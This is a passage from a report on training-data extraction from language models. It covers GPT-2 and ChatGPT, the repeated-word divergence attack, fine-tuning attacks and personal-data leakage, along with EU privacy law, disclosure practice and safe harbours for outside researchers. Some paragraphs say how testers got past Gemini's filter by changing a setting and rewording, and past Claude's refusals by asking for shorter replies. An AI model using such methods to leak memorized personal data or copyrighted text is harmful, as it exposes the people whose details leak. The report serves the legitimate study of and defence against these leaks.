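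The fine-tuning attack produced much less personal data. After fine-tuning on extracted passages, gpt-3.5-turbo produced four telephone numbers or email addresses, in three of 1,000 outputs, and GPT-4 produced two. Yet nearly a quarter of the fine-tuned gpt-3.5-turbo's outputs contained copied text, so the amount of text an attack extracts does not reliably indicate how much of it is personal.

### Was the data already public?

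Every confirmed detail from GPT-2 was on the web or in Google's cache, so one objection is that the attacks revealed nothing new. That is a fair criticism of these particular attacks, since searching the web for a stranger's telephone number is usually faster than looking through 600,000 samples of GPT-2's output.

The researchers' checks could not detect private text, so their results are weak evidence that models leak only public data. Nasr and colleagues note that commercial models also train on licensed or proprietary data, and that developers increasingly use medical, financial and legal records. The attacks do not show that ChatGPT leaked private records, but they could not have ruled it out.

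Public information can also become unavailable, and GPT-2 reproduced some text that was no longer on the web. A model could expose someone's deleted address in the same way, but Carlini and colleagues did not report such a case. Their example is a set of error logs.

The other argument is based on contextual integrity, the theory that privacy depends on whether information stays within the setting for which someone shared it. GPT-2 reproduced the full contact details of a person who had posted them for people interested in a software project. A chatbot that gives the same telephone number to someone with an unrelated question takes it out of that setting, even though the number was never secret.

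A model can also combine public facts into a false statement. GPT-2 reproduced the Instagram biography of a pornography producer, then wrongly described an American fashion model as a pornography actress. *Privacy and Data Protection Risks in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Barberá and Popa-Fabre, 2025) describes a German journalist who had reported on criminal trials and found that a chatbot falsely named him as the perpetrator of the crimes. This claim is not extracted text, so the counts above exclude it, but it shows how information that was harmless in its original setting can harm someone in another.

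How much context should matter is partly a question of values, but European law does not exempt personal data just because it is public. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's national privacy authorities, found in December 2024 that scraping data from the public internet counts as processing under EU data-protection law, according to *AI model developers to see EU privacy watchdogs’ guidelines* (Newman, 2026).

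### Finding a chosen person's details

The attacks on GPT-2 and ChatGPT extracted whatever the models happened to output. They are strong evidence that an outsider can obtain real people's contact details, but much weaker evidence that someone could get a chosen person's telephone number.

Suppose that a model's training data contain contact details for ten million people, and an attack extracts those of 1,000. The attack has leaked personal data, but the chance that it exposed a particular person is only one in 10,000, so it would be of little use to a stalker looking for one person's details.

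Carlini and colleagues chose not to develop a method for extracting a particular person's data, which they recognised could do more harm than untargeted extraction. The closest test on a commercial model is the targeted fine-tuning attack by Nasr and colleagues, but it was aimed at documents rather than people. An attacker using it to find a stranger's phone number would have needed the text just before the number in the training data, which most people looking for one would not have.

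Results from smaller models are mixed. *The Secret Sharer* reports recovering a few credit card and social security numbers, whose format was known in advance. But simple techniques largely failed to extract sensitive data from BERT, an early language model, after it was trained on clinical notes, according to the review of earlier work in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues, 2025).

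An attacker who targets a person must also get the right details for that person. The counts for ChatGPT do not measure this, because a telephone number passed the preprint's check if it occurred anywhere in the web collection, even if the model had attached it to the wrong name.

### How one person's data affects another's

People can ask a company to delete their data, and companies add new data when they retrain a model. Borkar and colleagues tested whether these changes affect people whose data stay in the training set.

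In their main experiments, they fine-tuned the largest GPT-2 model on Wikipedia articles into which they had inserted email addresses from the Enron collection, each exactly once. They then gave the model 25,000 prompts of ten tokens each, taken from web text, and searched the outputs for addresses from the training data. They had first checked that the original model output none of these addresses in response to the same prompts, so they could be confident that the fine-tuning was responsible.

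#### Adding addresses

The researchers trained ten models on increasing shares of the addresses, from 10% to 100%. Each training set included all the addresses in the smaller ones. With top-*k* sampling, they extracted 57 addresses from the model trained on half of the addresses and 283 from the model trained on all of them, so doubling the number of addresses led to about five times as many leaks.

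Some of that increase came from addresses that had been in the training data all along. In the most extreme case, the model trained on the full set leaked more than seven times as many of the first 10% of addresses as the model trained on only that 10%. In 41 of the researchers' 45 comparisons between a smaller and a larger training set, the model trained on the larger set leaked more of the original addresses. The comparisons are not independent, because they reuse the same ten models, but such a lopsided result is unlikely to be chance.

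#### Removing addresses

In another experiment, the researchers deleted every address they had extracted, fine-tuned the original model again on the remaining data, and repeated the same prompts. The new model output addresses that the first one had not. They kept deleting and retraining, and after four rounds no more addresses came out.

Retraining involves randomness, which alone could have produced new leaks. To check this, the researchers also retrained five control models without deleting anything. In all five comparisons, the models with deletions leaked more new addresses than the controls. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses had a similar effect.

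The newly exposed addresses had unusually low perplexity in the first model, so they were probably close to leaking even then. Deletion protected the people whose addresses the researchers removed, and eventually these prompts extracted nothing. But in the meantime deletion exposed other people, and different prompts might still have extracted more.

#### Training on similar names

An address could also become extractable long after the model had trained on it. Such cases accounted for up to a third of the memorization in some experiments. The cause was often later text that contained the same names. For example, training on text about several people called John could make one John's address extractable.

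When the researchers removed later text that shared names with the affected addresses, only 10 of the 177 addresses (6%) remained extractable. Part of this drop would have happened anyway. In a smaller test, four addresses were extractable only 36% of the time after retraining on a different selection of text. That is still well above 6%, so the shared names probably mattered a great deal.

These experiments used planted email addresses and models with at most 8 billion parameters, so the effects may differ in size in commercial chatbots. The experiments do show that one person's exposure can depend on other people's data. A company that deletes a customer's details and then checks only for those details could miss a new leak of someone else's.

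### When is a model legally anonymous?

This study, which Google researchers co-wrote, includes the same disclaimer as Google's Gemma 3 report, that a model does not "contain" its training data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies only to information about identifiable people. If regulators accept that a trained model contains no such information, the model counts as anonymous, and nobody can use the GDPR to demand that a company erase their details from its weights.

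Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that language models store no personal data, because training breaks text into tokens and retains only mathematical relationships between them. On this view, a company that merely stores a model is not processing personal data. The GDPR still applies to the training and to any personal data in the model's inputs and outputs.

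Like OpenAI's description of weights as "large strings of numbers", this argument does not settle whether someone can recover a real person's telephone number from the weights.

The European Data Protection Board rejected the general claim five months later, in Opinion 28/2024. It concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous and that authorities must judge each case. To count as anonymous, a model must meet two conditions:

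- The likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in its training data directly from the model is insignificant.
- The likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, whether or not the user intends to, is also insignificant.

Authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to extract personal data. Under the Board's approach, whether a model is legally anonymous therefore depends on how well it resists extraction.

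It would have been hard to argue that gpt-3.5-turbo met these conditions in the summer of 2023, because anyone could repeat a word in a prompt, and $200 was enough to obtain real contact details for dozens of people. But some memorized passages would take 10²¹ attempts to extract, which nobody is reasonably likely to make. If a telephone number takes a few hundred attempts, an authority would have to decide whether the likelihood of extracting it is insignificant.

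The usual 50-token test is poorly suited to this decision because it can miss details as short as a telephone number. A good result might also become outdated if someone discovers a new attack or the developer retrains the model after deleting some people's data.

The two positions also differ on how much output filters help. Under Hamburg's approach, a filter that reliably keeps personal data out of a chatbot's answers would largely solve the problem. Under the Board's approach, the filter would make personal data harder to obtain through queries, but someone with direct access to the weights might still be able to recover it from the model.

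### Developments in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, the Board published a non-binding report by Isabel Barberá on managing the privacy risks of language models. The report recommends impact assessments, audits and incident response plans, according to the law firm Morais Leitão. On July 8, 2026, the Board published draft guidelines on web scraping for generative AI, which also cover companies that rely on others to do the scraping, according to Alston & Bird's *EU regulators outline GDPR requirements for AI web scraping*.

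The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, is preparing its own guidance under Convention 108, a 1981 data-protection treaty. In June 2025, the treaty's committee endorsed the report by Barberá and Popa-Fabre, who cite the attacks on GPT-2 and ChatGPT as evidence that models memorize personal data. They warn that memorization may conflict with the principles that organisations should collect only the personal data they need and keep it only as long as necessary.

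The Council of Europe's *Draft Guidelines on Privacy and Data Protection* of May 12, 2026 go further than the Hamburg authority would. They discuss how hard it can be to erase personal data "embedded in model parameters" on request, which assumes that weights can contain personal data. They also say that a false statement about an identifiable person may be personal data, which would cover the claim about the German journalist. Under the draft, if an assessment finds that a use of personal data is incompatible with the treaty, safeguards may not be enough, and the organisation should not go ahead.

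Council of Europe records show that the committee took note of a presentation on the draft guidelines at its 2026 plenary. *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a revised version followed on August 26 and that the committee planned to adopt the guidelines in November. The guidelines would interpret the treaty without adding new obligations. The August version cautions that a system may be processing personal data even when none appears in the user's input or the final output. On this reading, a developer could not show that a system processes no personal data merely by pointing to outputs that contain none.

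## Outside testing compared with developers' own testing

Developers have better access to their models than anyone else, but most of the public evidence that commercial models leak training text comes from outsiders. How much this counts against developers' own tests depends partly on who the outsiders were and how they found the leaks.

### Who ran the attacks

Most of the testers had some tie to the industry. Many worked for a competitor of the company whose model they attacked, and two of those who attacked GPT-2 worked for its developer, OpenAI. The table shows the affiliations that the authors listed.

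| Study | Developers of the main targets | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2020) | OpenAI | Four at Google, two at OpenAI, one at Apple, five at universities |
| ChatGPT, preprint (2023) | OpenAI | Seven at Google DeepMind, three at universities |
| ChatGPT and Gemini, peer-reviewed version (2025) | OpenAI, Google | Six at Google DeepMind, four at universities |
| Books (2026) | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI | Four at Stanford, one of them also at Yale |

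Most of this evidence comes from one small research community with overlapping teams. Five of the ten people who wrote the ChatGPT preprint had worked on the GPT-2 attack, and A. Feder Cooper worked on both the preprint and the research on extracting books.

Part of the study by Nasr and colleagues was internal testing, because Christopher Choquette-Choo of Google DeepMind ran the experiments on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Cooper was a full-time employee of Microsoft, OpenAI's co-defendant in the New York lawsuits, during the book experiments. Ahmed and colleagues disclose this and ask readers not to attribute the results to Microsoft.

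### How developers learned of the attacks

Two OpenAI employees co-wrote the paper on the GPT-2 attack, and other OpenAI staff searched the training set for the samples. None of the later studies in the table had this kind of confirmation from the developer. Carlini and colleagues noted that they could not warn everyone training a large model before publishing, and hoped that publication would prompt other companies to discuss the problem.

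Researchers discovered the ChatGPT attack by accident. On July 11, 2023, Milad Nasr was working on an unrelated paper and noticed that ChatGPT behaved strangely when a prompt contained "poem poem poem". The team did not understand what they had found until July 31, when they compared the output with the Pile and saw long matches. They sent OpenAI a draft on August 30 and published on November 28, 90 days later. They also shared their results with the developers of the open models they had tested.

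Security researchers commonly wait ninety days before publishing a software flaw, which gives the company time to fix it before attackers learn about it. In this case the wait gave less protection than usual because, as Nasr and colleagues point out, other people had found the same trick in early August and at least one had posted about it on social media. Anyone who saw such a post and recognised the output as training data could have used the attack for nearly four months.

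OpenAI cooperated with the researchers. The preprint thanks the company for helping mitigate the flaw, and OpenAI later gave the team access to GPT-4 fine-tuning and free credits that helped pay for an attack on its own model.

Ahmed and colleagues discovered in August 2025 that they could extract books, and they notified Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI on September 9. The first three acknowledged the message, but the researchers report no acknowledgement from xAI. They waited 90 days, until December 9, before making their findings public. The method still worked on some of the systems by then.

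### What the researchers advised developers to test

After the ChatGPT attack, the researchers advised developers to test the base model, the aligned model and the complete product, because each test can miss something that another would catch.

Testing the base model does not show what the public can extract from the aligned chatbot. A base model trained on the web can also write hate speech, but that does not prove the chatbot will. Developers therefore need to test the aligned model too, using attacks as well as ordinary requests.

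The complete product can behave differently from the model alone. When Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract books from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's filter at first cut off the text. They got past it by changing a setting and rewording their request. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they avoided refusals by asking for shorter replies. A developer who tested only the model, without its filters and settings, would have missed these weaknesses.

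Nasr and colleagues also recommend the prefix test because checking whether a model completes known passages is much easier than anticipating every prompt an attacker might invent.

The researchers advised companies to combine their own testing with testing by users and outside organisations. Although about 100 million people were using ChatGPT each week by November 2023, probably for more than a billion hours in total, as far as the researchers could tell, nobody had noticed how readily it could leak training data.

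### Can developers' own tests be trusted alone?

People often cite the ChatGPT attack as evidence that nobody should rely on a developer's own evaluation. The best argument for this view is that a developer could have honestly followed the field's usual procedure and still got the wrong answer. When Nasr and colleagues ran the prefix test on passages that ChatGPT had already leaked, the chat model completed only 3.5% of them, while a related model completed 75%. Outsiders could not have corrected the mistake by testing the base model, because OpenAI had not released it.

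Companies also decide which results to publish. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that no leading developer had published reproducible evaluations of its safeguards. Google and Meta have since published memorization rates, but outsiders still cannot repeat the tests on the original training data. A company facing copyright lawsuits has a reason not to publish a high rate. The news publishers allege that OpenAI concealed its search tools from the court. This remains unproven, but if true, it would be a further reason for distrust.

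OpenAI was in the best position to find the flaw because it had the base model and the real training data. Its staff could easily have tried a prompt that repeated "poem" 50 times. The attack is therefore also an argument for more imaginative testing inside the company.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows what tests it ran on gpt-3.5-turbo. Nasr and colleagues suspect that it examined the model's privacy, because public descriptions of GPT-4 and Copilot include sections on the subject. The public record does not show whether OpenAI's tests missed the leak, OpenAI found it and released the model anyway, or OpenAI never tested this model for memorization, so the attack is weak evidence that its evaluation failed. More testers would help if the tests missed the leak, but a duty to publish results would matter more if OpenAI knew about it.

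Outsiders nearly missed the flaw too. The usual attack had barely worked on ChatGPT, and Nasr's team then took 20 days to recognise what the new prompt was producing. Their success owed a good deal to luck, which suggests that a larger and more varied group of testers will find more flaws, but not that outsiders have better methods.

Most of the testers also worked for Google, which competes with OpenAI and had something to gain. This doesn't make the ChatGPT result less reliable, since anyone could search the web for the published passages. A conflict of interest matters more when testers choose what to attack and when to stop. The researchers tried only the divergence attack on Gemini 1.5 Pro, although fine-tuning had worked on more of OpenAI's models. There may have been a practical reason, but their weak result on Gemini would be more reassuring if a team without Google employees had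 tried both methods.

A low memorization rate on a finished chatbot does not establish that the model will not leak its training text, whoever ran the test. The evidence does not support a general distrust of developers. Only the developer can measure how much of the whole training set a model has memorized, but outsiders are more likely to try something the developer did not think of, such as the divergence attack that Google later ran on its own models.

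The GPT-2 study came closest to combining outside testing with developers' own testing, because OpenAI checked the team's samples against the training data. A developer could run the same check for outside researchers studying a commercial model without publishing its training data.

### Obstacles to outside testing

Outside testers need the developer's permission. In early 2024, Longpre and colleagues reviewed the policies of seven AI companies and found that most companies' terms of service prohibited attempts to get around safeguards, even for research. A company could sue a researcher or close their account without explanation.

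The researchers knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public interest research. They withheld most of the details to protect people's anonymity, so it is hard to judge how common such suspensions were or whether any were justified.

The study describes a case similar to extraction. Reid Southen, an artist and one of the study's authors, had worked with others to show that the image generator Midjourney produced what they called visual plagiarism. Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning. Without refunds, such suspensions soon cost hundreds of dollars, and Midjourney made it difficult to open new accounts by blocking credit cards and email addresses. Its terms also warned that if users knowingly infringed copyright and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

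OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely, and it worked with the team that attacked ChatGPT. But a threat that hardly troubles Google employees may stop a graduate student who needs the same account for other work. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that they heard mainly from people who had gone ahead with their research, so their evidence largely leaves out those whom the rules deterred.

Two US laws add to the uncertainty because it is unclear how they apply to unusual chatbot prompts. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows lawsuits over unauthorised access to a computer, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows them over attempts to get around technical protections for copyrighted works. OpenAI has argued in court that *The New York Times* was hacking when it tested ChatGPT for copies of its articles.

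Permission alone would leave several technical obstacles:

- Outsiders rarely get detailed token probabilities, or access to both the base model and the aligned one.
- When a product withholds text, they often can't tell whether a filter blocked the prompt, the model refused or the interface cut off the answer.
- Without the training data, they can confirm only text that is also available somewhere else.
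- Companies change and withdraw their models, as Anthropic did when it dropped Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat interface, so another team may be unable to repeat a test.

For this last reason, Ahmed and colleagues ran their main experiments within about a month. Even in that time, GPT-4.1 sometimes refused a request and later complied with an identical one.

Some companies run access programmes for researchers, which can help, as OpenAI's support for the work on GPT-4 did. But the company decides whom to admit. Longpre and colleagues report that unsuccessful applicants often receive no reply, and describe a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI improves an applicant's chances.

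### Legal and technical safe harbours

Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers make two voluntary commitments to protect good-faith researchers. One is a legal safe harbour, under which a company would promise not to sue researchers who follow its rules for disclosing flaws. The company would treat their tests as authorised access and waive any terms of service that prohibit such tests.

Under a technical safe harbour, the company would try not to suspend these researchers' accounts, and would restore any it suspended by mistake. Universities or other independent bodies could decide who qualifies, which would make it harder for a company to admit only friendly researchers. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for research on Meta's social media data.

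The protection would depend on what a person did, which a court could examine afterwards, so criminals could not keep it just by calling themselves researchers. Someone who extracted telephone numbers to harass people would break the rules and lose the protection. Under the proposal, companies would also lose the sole discretion over what counts as good faith that Meta's and Anthropic's policies then gave them. With that discretion, a company could withdraw its promise as soon as a finding embarrassed it.

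One proposed rule fits extraction research badly. If a flaw exposes other people's data, the researcher must stop testing, report the flaw immediately and delete all copies of the data. Applied strictly, this rule would have ended the ChatGPT study at the first real telephone number, before anyone could measure how often such details appeared. A safe harbour for such research would need to let researchers keep enough personal data, under suitable protection, to count and check it.

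After reading a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour from conventional security research to "academic model safety research", although the exact scope remained unclear. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, then made the case to US policymakers, pointing out that Congress had encouraged companies to protect security researchers but not AI safety researchers.

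In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) announced a standard safe harbour for AI testing. HackerOne runs programmes that reward people for reporting security flaws, so it has a commercial interest in more testing. According to CyberScoop, the framework builds on a US Justice Department policy, announced four years earlier, of not bringing criminal charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. That policy does not stop a company from suing a researcher or closing their account. HackerOne's framework could protect researchers from both, but only at companies that adopt it.

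### Reporting a leak

A researcher who finds a leak must work out whom to tell. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know about existing ways to report flaws, particularly those at OpenAI and Anthropic. Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports, which matters to anyone who fears losing an account.

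Extraction attacks are especially awkward to report. The same method may work on several companies' models, and the researcher has to contact each company because they do not normally share reports. How to classify memorization as a flaw is also unclear. Anthropic's and Google's forms are for security vulnerabilities, and OpenAI has separate forms for vulnerabilities and harmful content, so a model's reproduction of a news article might not fit any of them.

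The FLARE-AI project offers a common form that accepts any kind of flaw and can send one report to several organisations. Its designers consulted 49 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Developers told them that a useful report must identify the model's version and how the tester accessed it, but most existing forms collected only the model's name. These details matter for extraction because a chat website and an API can apply different safeguards to the same model. A better form would complement a safe harbour rather than replace one, because it does not protect the person who fills it in.

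### What companies and governments offered in 2026

OpenAI invites "hackers acting in good faith" to report security flaws and pays for some reports. The rules of its separate bounty for safety problems are less favourable to extraction research. They exclude jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. OpenAI considers flaws outside the bounty's listed categories case by case, if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

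A repeated-word prompt might meet the last condition, because OpenAI can block it. The memorized text in the weights cannot be fixed so simply. The rule therefore favours reports of a single exploit over evidence of the underlying vulnerability.

OpenAI's safety bounty covers outputs that reveal the company's own proprietary information, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*. A researcher who extracted a stranger's address or a newspaper article would probably have to rely on the case-by-case rule.

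OpenAI pays much more for attacks on risks it has chosen in advance. In a private programme on biological dangers, it doubled its reward from $25,000 to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that defeats every part of a set challenge. Such a programme can test a known safeguard thoroughly, but it is less likely to find a problem nobody was looking for, such as the ChatGPT leak.

Governments have concentrated on incidents, meaning events that have already caused harm. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre and colleagues cite Article 73 of the EU's AI Act and the US AI Action Plan as early steps towards mandatory incident reporting, though the Action Plan is a policy document, not a law. Neither gives independent researchers a right to test a model, and they still need the developer's consent to examine its base version or search its training data.
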